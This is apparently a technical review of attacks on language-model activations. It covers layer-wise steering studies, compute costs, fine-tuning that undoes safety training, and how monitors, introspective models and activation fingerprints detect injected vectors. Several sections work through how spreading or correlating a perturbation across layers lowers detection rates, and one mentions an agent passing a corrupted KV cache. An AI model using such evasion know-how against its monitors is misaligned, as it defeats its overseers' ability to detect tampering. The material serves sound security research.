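An attack on a model's internal layers is harder when the perturbation must be larger, takes more computation to find, or requires more access to the model's internals to apply. A large perturbation may exceed a limit or attract attention. Spreading the perturbation over more layers may reduce one of these requirements and increase another.

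In theory, spreading a perturbation of fixed total norm across k equally sensitive layers makes its effect √k times as large as applying it to one layer. A direct test would compare perturbing one layer with perturbing several, using the same total norm and the same prompts. The closest published experiments study activation steering, and most of them steer models towards behaviour that developers want.

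### A Gaussian schedule over depth

In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) steered seven open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models towards honesty. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

For each layer, the researchers collected activations from pairs of prompts, one designed to elicit an honest answer and the other a dishonest one. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most. This gave one steering direction per layer. At layer l they added that direction with strength

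αₗ = exp(−(l − μ)² / (2σ²)),

where μ is the layer at the peak of the curve and σ sets its width. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and 0.14 at layers 8 and 24.

They scored the models on MASK, a benchmark of more than 1,500 examples that separates dishonesty from ignorance. Each test pressures the model to say something false, and most tests also include a neutral question to elicit its belief. One category has no such question because its instructions give the model private facts and encourage it to misrepresent them. A judge model interprets the answers, and the honesty score generally depends on whether what the model says under pressure matches its belief.

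On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Gaussian schedule raised the honesty score from 20.8 to 38.0. Three other models show how it compared with steering a single layer:

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

On Mistral, steering one layer did better than the whole schedule by 7.8 points. On the two Qwen models, single-layer steering did worse than no steering. This is odd because the researchers had tuned the layer and strength on a quarter of the benchmark, and a search that included very weak steering should have found a setting about as good as none. The search may have left out weak settings, or the chosen settings may not have carried over to the other examples. Chance may also have played a part, since the drops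 of 2.6 and 2.5 points are each only about 1.6 standard errors, assuming 1,500 independent examples. Beating a baseline that fails to improve honesty is weak evidence for spreading.

Góral and colleagues also report their results inconsistently. They write in the abstract that the Gaussian schedule beats both no steering and single-layer steering on six of the seven models, but in the conclusion that it beats single-layer steering on five. They discuss Mistral as the clearest exception and do not name another.

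### Were the budgets equal?

Góral and colleagues write that their comparison with single-layer steering controls for total steering energy, but their tuning procedure does not. They chose the layer and strength for the single-layer version in one search and the centre and width of the Gaussian in another, without requiring the two versions to have the same total energy.

The best single-layer setting for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 10 with strength 2. If every steering direction has length 1, as principal components normally do, this perturbation has a norm of 2. A Gaussian schedule with a peak of 1 and a width of σ layers has a sum of norms of about 2.5σ and a joint norm of about 1.3√σ. Its joint norm would equal 2 at a width of about 2.3 layers. Its sum of norms would equal 2 at a width of about 0.8 layers, which puts nearly all the steering in three neighbouring layers. At a width of 4 layers,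 the joint norm would be 2.7 and the sum of norms 10, both larger than the single-layer perturbation's norm of 2.

Perturbation lengths are also hard to compare across layers because activation norms tend to grow with depth. A vector of length 2 is probably larger relative to the activations at layer 10 than at layer 16.

A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B did fix the budget. It compared the Gaussian schedule with three other ways of dividing the same total:

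- a random split across all layers
- a uniform split across all layers
- a box, which divides the total evenly within a band of neighbouring layers centred on the best single layer

The Gaussian schedule gave the highest honesty score on both models. Góral and colleagues conclude that the shape of the perturbation's distribution across layers matters as well as its total strength.

They say they held the "total steering norm" fixed, but they do not define it. It could be the sum of the layers' norms or the joint norm, and the choice affects the comparison. Suppose the Gaussian has a width of 4 layers in a 32-layer model. If the sum of norms is fixed at 10, a uniform split gives each layer 0.31 and has a joint norm of 1.8, compared with 2.7 for the Gaussian. If the joint norm is instead fixed at 2.7, the uniform split gives each layer 0.47, and the norms sum to 15. The uniform version is therefore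 about 50% stronger when the joint norm is fixed than when the sum is fixed, which might be enough to change the ranking.

The Gaussian schedule also had a tuning advantage, because its centre and width came from a search on MASK itself. A uniform split has no such settings. Of the three rivals, the box gives the fairest comparison, because it did use information about the best layer.

This experiment is good evidence that dividing steering evenly over the whole model wastes some of it. It doesn't settle whether spreading steering works better than concentrating it in one layer, because the equal-budget comparison did not test single-layer steering.

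### From honesty to attacks

Steering towards honesty and attacking a model both rely on finding layers where an added vector changes behaviour, so a schedule that works for one might be a reasonable first guess for the other. An attacker could reverse the steering directions to make a model less honest, but Góral and colleagues did not test this. For very small perturbations, reversing the direction reverses the effect. But at the strengths they used, the response may be far from linear, so the best layers for lowering honesty could differ from the best layers for raising it.

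Góral and colleagues also used one fixed direction per layer for every prompt, whereas PGD computes new directions for each prompt and adjusts each one as the perturbations at other layers change. Fixed directions can overlap or interfere in ways that an optimised attack would correct. A schedule that helps fixed directions might therefore add little to PGD, which can already shift the budget between layers.

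The experiment also maximised a score, but comparing attacks by perturbation size requires finding the smallest perturbation that reaches a given score. Suppose perturbing one layer reaches its best score of 30 with a norm of 1, while spreading the perturbation takes a norm of 3 to reach 30 but eventually reaches 38. Spreading gives the higher best score, but an attacker who only needs 30 can use a smaller perturbation at the single layer.

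Steering strongly at one layer can make a model's text incoherent before its behaviour changes enough. Smaller changes at many layers might avoid this. Incoherence is a problem for an attacker who wants a readable harmful answer, but not for one who only wants the model to fail.

### Steering every layer

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, compared steering at one layer with steering at all layers, using vectors derived from fine-tuning. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to the weights, to produce a behaviour. For each layer, they then calculated how fast the activation changes as the adapter's strength rises from zero, and used the average of this rate over many prompts as the steering vector.

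The three target behaviours were answering through elaborate analogies, writing in bullet points and using archaic, overly sophisticated language. The researchers steered towards every combination of the three, and classifiers checked whether the answers showed each requested behaviour. The table gives the average adherence rate for steering and for the corresponding change to the weights. The last column shows how widely the all-layer steering was spread.

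| Model | Steering at one layer | Steering at all layers | Changing the weights | Effective layer count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% | 11.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% | 20.3 |

Steering every layer helped with all three behaviours on Qwen. On Gemma, the small average gain combines a rise from 35.4% to 45.6% for sophisticated language with a fall from 60.1% to 56.9% for bullet points. On Mistral, adherence to the analogy style dropped from 16.6% to 0.3%, which accounts for most of the overall decline.

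The effective layer count measures how evenly a perturbation is divided. If pₗ is the share of the total squared length at layer l, the count is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_L²),

where L is the number of layers. An equal split over K layers gives a count of K, and a perturbation in one layer gives 1. In the invented three-layer example from the theory, the best joint split had lengths proportional to 12, 4 and 3. The squared shares are 85%, 9% and 5%, and the effective layer count is about 1.4.

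These three models show no clear relationship between the count and the benefit. Qwen had the lowest count and gained the most, but Mistral had a lower count than Gemma and lost adherence. The count also doesn't measure total size, since doubling every vector leaves it unchanged.

Kunda and colleagues did not match the size of the two versions. All-layer steering added a full vector at every layer instead of dividing one budget across the layers. It also used adapters trained at all layers, whereas the single-layer adapters acted only at the chosen layer. The differences in the table therefore reflect different vectors as well as the number of layers.

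The researchers chose the single layer by how clearly its activations separated text that showed the behaviour from text that didn't, rather than by steering at each layer and keeping the best one. A better-chosen layer might narrow the gap on Qwen or widen it on Mistral.

In one example from Nelwan and Wicaksono's *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), steering three well-chosen layers raised the probability of the target answer far more than steering all 32. Steering all the layers raised it from 8% to 16%. Steering layers 26, 28 and 29 raised it to 38%, and steering layers 19, 20 and 21 raised it to 100%. An exhaustive search selected layers 0, 17 and 19, which also gave 100%. This is only one test question, and the probabilities do not show how large each perturbation was.

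### The number of layers as a strength control

Intervening in more layers can also make the intervention stronger. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, studied this with DIRECTER, a method that increases a model's attention to instructions. It multiplies the stored attention keys of the instruction tokens, usually by 100, in a chosen set of layers, rather than adding vectors to the residual stream. Keys are the vectors that attention uses to compute the weight of each earlier token.

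Kang and Kim measured how far this moved the model's internal representations. The shift grew smoothly as they steered more layers, beginning with the most sensitive. Small increases in the multiplier had a large effect, but further increases made little difference, probably because attention weights must add up to 1, so little is left to move once the multiplier has moved most of the weight.

Fixed steering of one or two layers slightly improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit rules such as avoiding commas. Steering more layers lowered accuracy steeply, so a larger shift did not mean better results.

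DIRECTER avoids this by adjusting the number of layers for each new token. It starts by steering all 32 layers and checks which token ranks first. If that token had less than half the probability of the top token in the unsteered run, DIRECTER drops the less sensitive half of the layers and tries again. This raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%. Dropping layers in random order gave 80.2%, and dropping the most sensitive layers first gave 79.0%.

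These results suggest that an attacker who faces a separate cap at each layer could keep increasing an effect that has levelled off at one layer by perturbing more layers. They do not show that spreading a fixed amount of perturbation helps, because each additional layer adds to the total change. Wu and colleagues' comparison of quotas and pools has a similar limitation, because they fixed the number of attention heads but not the norm.

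### Computation

Computing gradients for many layers takes little more compute than computing them for one early layer. The backward pass works from the loss towards the input, and it must calculate the gradient at each layer's activation before moving to the previous layer. An attacker who perturbs the first layer of a 32-layer model therefore already has the gradients for the other 31. The only extra work is adding the vectors and projecting them onto the budget, which takes little compute compared with running the model. The vectors also need little memory. With 4,096 numbers per activation, perturbing 32 layers at 100 token positions requires about 13 million numbers, while a model of that width may have 8 billion weights.

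The earliest perturbed layer largely determines how much computation each PGD step takes. If an attacker optimises towards a fixed answer in a 32-layer model and perturbs only the activations after layer 24, the text and the first 24 layers' activations stay the same at every step. The attacker can therefore compute and store those activations once. Over 50 steps, the forward passes require 24 + 50 × 8 = 424 layer computations, compared with 50 × 32 = 1,600 if the perturbation enters at the start of the model. The backward pass can also stop at layer 24.

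Adding late layers to an attack that starts early therefore takes almost no extra computation, but adding an early layer to a late attack could nearly quadruple the computation for the forward runs. Starting late saves computation only during the search for a perturbation. When the model later generates text under the attack, each new token still has to pass through every layer.

Storing the early activations gives exactly the same result as recomputing them. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2026) save computation with an approximate method. An iterative attack normally runs the whole network forwards and backwards at every step, and the usual way to reduce computation is to run fewer steps. Hou and colleagues instead choose which layers to recompute at each step, which avoids work that largely repeats the previous step.

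For example, an attack of 10 steps on a 12-layer network needs 120 layer computations in the forward direction. With a limit of 60, early stopping allows 5 complete steps. Selective recomputation could allow all 10 steps by recomputing an average of 6 layers in each, but each step is less accurate because it uses outdated values for the skipped layers.

Hou and colleagues report that, with the same amount of computation, their method consistently produced stronger attacks than existing methods. In adversarial training, it achieved comparable performance with 30% of the original computation. These results concern which layers to recompute and do not show that an attacker should perturb those layers. A perturbation that changes at many layers on every step might even make the stored values go out of date sooner.

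Choosing which layers to perturb also takes computation. Gradient norms are quick to compute but can be misleading when the perturbation is large. Testing each layer separately is more direct but takes at least one run per layer. DIRECTER ranks its layers this way, which raised the average wait for the first token from 0.028 to 1.16 seconds. Testing combinations takes many more runs, because a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers.

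Spreading might also reduce the number of steps an attack needs, though the evidence for this comes from training a defence. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that when models were trained against PGD perturbations of their activations, perturbing five sites, from the embedding to layer 30, lowered the attack success rate to a given level in fewer training steps than perturbing any single layer. This measures how quickly the model became safer, not how quickly an attacker could succeed against a finished model. If each site had its own limit of the same size, the five-site perturbation could also have had a joint norm √5 (about 2.2) times that of a single-layer perturbation.

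### How many activations must an attacker control?

To spread a perturbation, an attacker must be able to change activations at every chosen layer. Someone who runs the whole model already has this access, but a host that runs one block of layers in a shared network has no access to the other layers. Even within one layer, an attacker may be able to change activations for only some tokens, or only some entries of each activation.

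Fort measured how much output an attacker can dictate with a given amount of such control. The attacker chooses a sequence of random tokens and tries to make the model produce exactly that sequence. Fort defined t_max as the length at which half of these attempts succeed and found that

t_max = κ f a / n.

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls, and f is the fraction of each token's activation entries that the attacker can change. The same perturbation must work in n different contexts, each with its own target. The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens that the attacker can determine in a single context by fully controlling one token's activations.

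On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, κ was 128.4. An attacker controlling the activation of a single token could therefore determine about 128 output tokens with a 50% success rate. Twelve combinations of a, f and n fell close to the predicted line. The law implies that an attacker controlling half the entries at two tokens can determine as many output tokens as one controlling all the entries at a single token.

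Fort expected κ to grow in proportion to d, the number of entries in an activation. To compare models, Fort calculated the attack resistance, which is the number of input bits an attacker must control for each output bit:

χ = 16d / (κ log₂ V),

where V is the vocabulary size and 16 is the number of bits per entry.

| Model | d | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
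| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Within the Pythia family, resistance stays between 15 and 25 even though the models differ 40-fold in size. Phi-1 has the same activation width as Pythia-1.4B but three times the resistance, so width alone does not determine how much an attacker can control. In the published version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025), Fort describes the results as upper-bound scaling laws for how susceptible models are to attack.

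All the detailed experiments perturbed activations at one site, directly after the embedding layer, and Fort mentions only exploratory runs deeper in the model. If control at four layers counted as four times as many entries, the law would raise the limit for Pythia-1.4B from about 128 output tokens to about 510. There is some logic to counting this way, because an attacker who writes at several layers can independently set activations that the model would normally compute from one another. But entries at different depths may not be equally useful.

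The law also doesn't account for the size of the perturbation, only for the number of entries the attacker controls. The optimisation that Fort describes has no projection step to limit the vectors' norm. An attacker who needs only a few entries may still have to change them a lot.

### Fine-tuning as an alternative

Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model instead of perturbing its activations. Kunda and colleagues' comparison of the two methods is unusually close because they applied the same adapters directly as weight changes and also converted them into steering vectors for all layers. The weight changes produced higher adherence on every model, by 11 percentage points on Qwen, 34 on Gemma and 43 on Mistral. This type of steering also takes more work to prepare, since the attacker has to fine-tune first.

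Góral and colleagues found the opposite for honesty. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, steering with their Gaussian schedule improved honesty more than LoRA adapters trained on the same honest and dishonest targets, though the adapters also improved it. The two studies examined different behaviours and trained their adapters differently, so neither method is clearly more effective in general.

Fine-tuning is a strong alternative to perturbation for attacks on safety behaviour. In a small experiment by Akram and colleagues, fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples undid much of the safety training, even in defended models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues examined attackers who can modify a model's internals and concluded that even defences designed to resist tampering "can be easily undone".

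Whether fine-tuning or PGD takes less compute depends partly on how many prompts the attacker has. Kunda and colleagues trained each adapter for 100 steps with 32 examples per step, a total of 3,200 examples. PGD with 50 steps runs the model forwards and backwards 50 times for each prompt. If the texts are equally long and a fine-tuning run of that size is sufficient, PGD uses more compute after 64 prompts. With the 300 optimisation steps that Fort used, PGD uses more from the eleventh prompt. A fixed steering vector needs no optimisation for each new prompt, but it cannot adapt to individual prompts.

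Spreading the perturbation across layers hardly affects this comparison. It adds little computation to each PGD step, and it would substantially reduce PGD's total computation only if it greatly reduced the number of steps. An attacker who has the weights also has little reason to keep the perturbation small, unless somebody else is checking the activations.

Spreading matters more to an attacker who can write to many layers but cannot change the weights. The malicious agent that passed a corrupted KV cache to another agent was in this position. DIRECTER also works through the KV cache, and its results confirm that altering the keys at many layers can change what a model writes. Kang and Kim warn that malicious actors could use this kind of control to get around safety training, but they tested only whether models followed ordinary instructions.

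## Is a spread perturbation harder to detect?

Spreading a perturbation across layers makes the change at each layer smaller, so it is less likely to set off an alarm that checks a single layer for unusual activations. A defender who can read the model's activations can also combine the readings from all layers into a pooled score. With a trusted copy of the model, the defender can recompute the activations and compare them with those from the suspect machine, often in a compressed form called a fingerprint. Whether spreading helps an attacker evade these other checks depends on what the defender knows and how the changes add up across layers.

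### Sixteen layers and a known direction

Suppose the attacker pushes the activations in a direction that the defender knows. At each of 16 layers, the defender measures how far the activation lies along this direction, subtracts the average for normal inputs and divides by the standard deviation for those inputs. Without an attack, each reading is then noise with a standard deviation (sigma) of 1. Assume for now that the noise is independent between layers and that a shift at one layer changes only that layer's reading.

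The defender sets an alarm at 3 sigma on every layer. A 4-sigma shift in one layer trips that layer's alarm unless the noise is below −1 sigma, so the alarm detects it about 84% of the time. With the same joint norm, the attacker could instead shift 16 layers by 1 sigma each, because √16 = 4. Each of these shifts trips its alarm only when the noise exceeds 2 sigma, which has a probability of about 2.3%. The chance that at least one of the 16 alarms goes off is 1 − 0.977¹⁶, or about 31%.

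The defender can recover the lost detection power by adding the 16 readings and dividing by 4, which brings the noise back to 1 sigma. The small shifts then raise this pooled score by 16/4 = 4 sigma, so a 3-sigma threshold catches them about 84% of the time. But the single large shift raises it by only 4/4 = 1 sigma and is caught about 2% of the time.

The table adds two scores whose thresholds produce as many false alarms as the 16 separate alarms do.

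| Score and threshold | False alarms | Catches one shift of 4 sigma | Catches 16 shifts of 1 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate alarm on each layer, 3 sigma | 2.1% | 84% | 31% |
| Sum of the readings, 3 sigma | 0.1% | 2% | 84% |
| Sum of the readings, 2.03 sigma | 2.1% | 15% | 98% |
| Sum of the squared readings, 29.4 | 2.1% | 57% | 57% |

A defender therefore needs both the separate alarms and the sum. With thresholds at 3 sigma, the two together catch either attack at least 84% of the time and raise false alarms at most 2.3% of the time. They are less reliable when the perturbation is spread across only some of the layers. Four shifts of 2 sigma also have a joint norm of 4, but they set off at least one separate alarm only about 51% of the time and the alarm on the sum about 16% of the time. The sum of squares depends only on the joint norm, so a test based on it catches an attack of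 this size about 57% of the time, however the attacker divides the perturbation.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give the best possible test for a known direction at one layer, assuming that ordinary activations follow a Gaussian distribution. With v for the direction, α for the strength and Σ for the covariance of ordinary activations, the shift stands out from the noise by

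α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

standard deviations. The formula also works for the readings of all layers joined into one vector. In the example it gives 4 for both attacks, so a defender who knew the split as well as the direction could catch them equally often. Spreading helps here only because the defender has to guess the split.

### An unknown direction

A defender who does not know the direction has to measure the whole deviation. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), a study of how language models process anomalous sentences, writes as

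d = √((y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)).

Here y is the activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. A deviation adds more to the distance in directions where ordinary activations vary little.

Measuring every direction also adds up the noise in all of them. If each activation has 4,096 numbers with unit noise in each, the squared distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of length 4 adds only 16, which is far too little to notice. A shift in one layer needs a length of about 19 to trigger a 3-sigma alarm 84% of the time.

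Spreading now gives the attacker an advantage. A joint norm of 19 allows a shift of about 4.8 at each of 16 layers, which adds 23 to each squared distance, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The separate alarms catch this about 5% of the time, not far above their false alarm rate of 2%. A single alarm on the sum of all layers' squared distances, with a 3-sigma threshold, catches it only about 2% of the time, because the sum includes the noise of 65,536 numbers.

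If the shifts all point the same way, the defender can do better by adding the 16 deviation vectors before measuring the length. The shifts then reinforce one another while the noise partly cancels, and the detection rate returns to about 84%. This fails if the attacker's direction differs from layer to layer, as it may when PGD chooses the perturbation.

Partial knowledge of the direction also helps. A defender with a library of 1,000 suspicious directions can test each one, with a stricter threshold of about 4.7 sigma to keep the overall false alarm rate at 0.1%. A shift along any of them then needs a length of about 5.7, much less than 19, to be detected 84% of the time. The library gives little protection against shifts in directions unlike those it contains.

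### Shifts that add up in the residual stream

The example treated the layers as separate, but the residual stream carries each shift forward. In the simplified model, where the layers' updates do not react to the shifts, 16 aligned shifts of length 1 move the last layer's activation by 16, while a single shift of length 4 moves it by 4.

How visible these deviations are depends on the noise, which may also accumulate. If each layer adds independent noise of 1 sigma, the noise at the last layer is 4 sigma, and the two deviations are 4 and 1 standard deviations of that noise. These values match those for the summed score because the residual stream already adds up the layers' contributions. The defender can recover the separate readings by subtracting each layer's activation from the next one.

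An attacker who needs only a certain final effect can use smaller shifts. Sixteen aligned shifts of 0.25 move the last activation by 4, as the single shift does, but have a joint norm of only 1. The two attacks look the same at the last layer, so spreading does not help the attacker evade a monitor that reads only that layer. However, a monitor of the changes between layers catches the single shift 84% of the time but the small ones only about 5% of the time.

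Detection also depends on the intermediate layers. A single shift of 4 near the start shows up in full at every later layer, while the spread perturbation has built up a deviation of only 2 halfway through. If the single shift comes at the last layer, all the earlier activations look normal.

Damping changes these results. If 90% of a deviation survives each layer, the 16 unit shifts add up to about 8.1 instead of 16. A single shift of 4 then fades to about 0.8 if it enters at the first of the 16 layers but remains 4 if it enters at the last. On an activation plateau, the damping may be much stronger for the small shifts than for the large one.

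Later layers can also rotate a perturbation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added vectors at layer 28 of a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and tracked their effect to layer 41, the last layer. The original vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the deviation there, so less than half the deviation's length lay along the original direction. A monitor that checks only that direction at the last layer would miss the rest. Vectors added at different layers may rotate by different amounts, so shifts that start out aligned may not stay aligned. If 16 unit shifts ended at right angles to each other, their combined length would be 4, no more than that of the single shift.

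Two perturbations with the same effect on behaviour can change the activations by different amounts. For example, both can make the same word likely but differ in the rest of the activation. A perturbation can also influence later tokens through attention and then fade at its original position, so a monitor that checks only the last layer at that position would detect little of it.

### Pooled scores in practice

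None of the following studies compares a spread perturbation with a concentrated one of equal effect. The closest comparison of detectors is in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026), which covers backdoors, jailbreak prompts and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes). All of these change the activations through text or altered weights, not through injected vectors.

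Their monitor works in four steps:

1. Record the activation of the last prompt token after every layer, and subtract each from the next.
2. Standardise every number in these differences using 200 clean examples. The length of the result is the layer's anomaly score.
3. Put the layer scores on a common scale and combine them into one Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the scores normally vary together.
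4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean inputs.

For comparison, Min and colleagues applied the same kind of score to the third-from-last layer alone. The table gives average results over 14 backdoors per model. Attack success is the share of inputs containing the backdoor's trigger that got past the monitor.

| Model | Attack success, one layer | Attack success, all layers | False alarms, one layer | False alarms, all layers |
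|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

The pooled score made a large difference only on Qwen2.5-7B, where one backdoor got past the single-layer monitor 70% of the time but never the pooled one. Its signal was strongest in the middle of the model, far from the monitored layer. The best layer for detection varied from layer 3 to layer 45 across models and attacks, so a defender who picks one layer in advance runs a considerable risk of picking a poor one.

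Pooling also missed signals that one layer showed clearly. On Llama-3-8B, one backdoor succeeded 30% of the time against the pooled score and 0.5% against the single layer. On Qwen2.5-14B, another succeeded 10% of the time against the pooled score and 2% against the single layer, which happened to be where its signal peaked. Min and colleagues attribute the Llama failure to a dispersed signal. But one layer caught nearly every attempt, so pooling probably diluted a strong local signal, as in the 16-layer example.

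The single-layer monitor covered one fixed layer, so the study does not test a separate alarm on every layer. Such alarms might have caught many of the backdoors that the single-layer monitor missed, though with more false alarms.

The correction for layers that vary together can work against the defender. Suppose an unusual but harmless prompt tends to raise every layer's reading, so that the noise at any two of the 16 layers has a correlation of 0.5. Even with the best test, the 16 shifts of 1 sigma then amount to a deviation of about 1.4 standard deviations instead of 4, because they resemble ordinary variation. The single shift of 4 sigma becomes easier to detect, at about 5.5 standard deviations. Spreading therefore hides a perturbation best when the shifts match how normal readings rise and fall together.

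With a false alarm rate of 12% to 16%, the pooled monitor blocks about one ordinary request in seven. It also needs separate calibration for each use, because calibration on general instructions did not carry over to email or code. It checks only the prompt's last token, before the model begins to answer, so it would not directly detect a vector added during generation.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes each layer's Mahalanobis distance from trusted data, and also tries a version limited to the directions in which trusted activations vary most. The limited version removes much of the noise that makes an unknown direction hard to find, but it cannot detect a perturbation outside those directions. Min and colleagues found the clearest anomalies in the dimensions that normally vary little.

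Activation detectors can fail against attackers who adapt to them, as Min and colleagues found for some backdoors.

### Models that notice an injected vector

A language model might report that something has changed its activations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials they added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to one layer at a time. To build each vector, they took the activations for a prompt about that word and subtracted the average activations for prompts about other words.

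Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly, so it may have detected some injections that it could not identify. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The success rate was highest for injections about two-thirds of the way through the model. With injections at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising that it had been injected.

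Detection also depended on the vector's direction. The model detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main test, and even then it detected only 9 of 100. The study suggests that the model may have a mechanism that reacts when activations differ from those expected in the context, perhaps only along certain directions. The evidence does not show whether this mechanism responds to a sudden change at one layer or to the accumulated deviation.

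In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify its content, and their guesses were often common, concrete words such as "apple". They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to identify it correctly. Detecting a deviation thus seems partly separate from identifying it.

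Training makes models much better at detecting injections. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report injections at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through. On 121 concepts absent from training, the detection rate ranged from 43.3% for Llama-3-8B to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with at most 8.1% before training. None of the trained models reported an injection on clean inputs in the main test. But when the researchers moved the injections in both training and testing to a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-9B, the model reported an injection on every clean input.

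Gemma's detection rate rose steeply with strength, from 0% at 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Spreading a vector of strength 2 evenly over 16 layers, while keeping the joint norm at 2, would put a strength of 0.5 at each layer. If detection depended on each layer separately, the model might miss the perturbation entirely. But if it depended on the accumulated deviation, 16 aligned vectors could add up to a strength of 8 and be easy to detect.

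One of their experiments makes the accumulated deviation seem more important. They predicted the deviation that a vector injected at layer 28 would produce by layer 41, and added it directly at layer 41. The model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 after a normal injection. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326. The model's report therefore depended on the direction of the deviation at the end of the model. A spread perturbation might produce the same deviation, but the researchers did not test one.

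The trained models detected directions similar to those of their training vectors, rather than anomalies in general. For vectors computed by other methods and scaled to the same length, detection ranged from 64% to 96% when they closely resembled the training vectors, and from 1% to 9% when they did not. Gemma also reported nothing for 94% of random vectors of the same length, partly because the training included random vectors as examples where the model should report nothing.

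Across five models, steering towards a wrong answer to a factual question succeeded more often after the detection training, with the rate for Gemma rising from 14.1% to 39.6%. The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A defender would therefore need to stop the answer when the model detects steering, and might do better to keep the detector in a separate model.

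### Recomputing the activations

The monitors described so far must separate a perturbation from the natural variation between prompts. A defender with the weights can remove most of that variation by running the same text through a trusted copy of the model, which should leave only numerical differences between machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes several such methods, in which a verifier replays the provider's output and checks that the activations match.

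*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the 128 largest entries of the last layer's activation once every 32 tokens. Large entries are more reproducible than small ones. At the 2,048th generated token in 2,000 runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent (the power of two in a number's binary form) disagreed for about 0.5% of the 128 largest entries, compared with 8.5% of all 4,096. The fingerprint made from the largest entries takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens.

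For the common 16-bit format bf16, the check accepts up to 38 mismatched exponents. Among entries whose exponents match, it accepts an average difference of up to 10 steps in the remaining digits and a median of up to 8. This format has 128 steps between consecutive powers of two, so 10 steps is 4% to 8% of an entry's value. The half-percent hardware noise that Shi and colleagues measured earlier in the model is about one step. A perturbation that changed the largest entries by a few percent might therefore pass. Ong and colleagues report that the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests.

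Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues write in *DiFR* (2025) that TOPLOC's threshold misses smaller deviations, such as those from quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Their method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activation by a random matrix to reduce thousands of numbers to between 2 and 32, then measures the Euclidean distance between the provider's result and the verifier's. They set the threshold from runs on honest hardware. With two output tokens, the method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

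A random projection roughly preserves relative distances in any direction, so the defender does not need to know the perturbation's direction. If a perturbation leaves a deviation as large as the honest noise and at a right angle to it, the squared distance doubles. With a 32-number fingerprint and Gaussian noise of a fixed level, the squared distance normally varies by about 25%, so the doubled value would be about 4 standard deviations above normal on a single token. But the squared distance also doubles if one honest machine is about 40% noisier than another, and with a threshold set high enough to accept both machines, the perturbation could go undetected.

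In tests by Karvonen and colleagues on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needed a larger fingerprint when the hardware was mismatched. To detect a reduced-precision KV cache with an AUC of 0.999, it needed about 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used the same type of graphics processor, and 7.25 bytes when they used different types.

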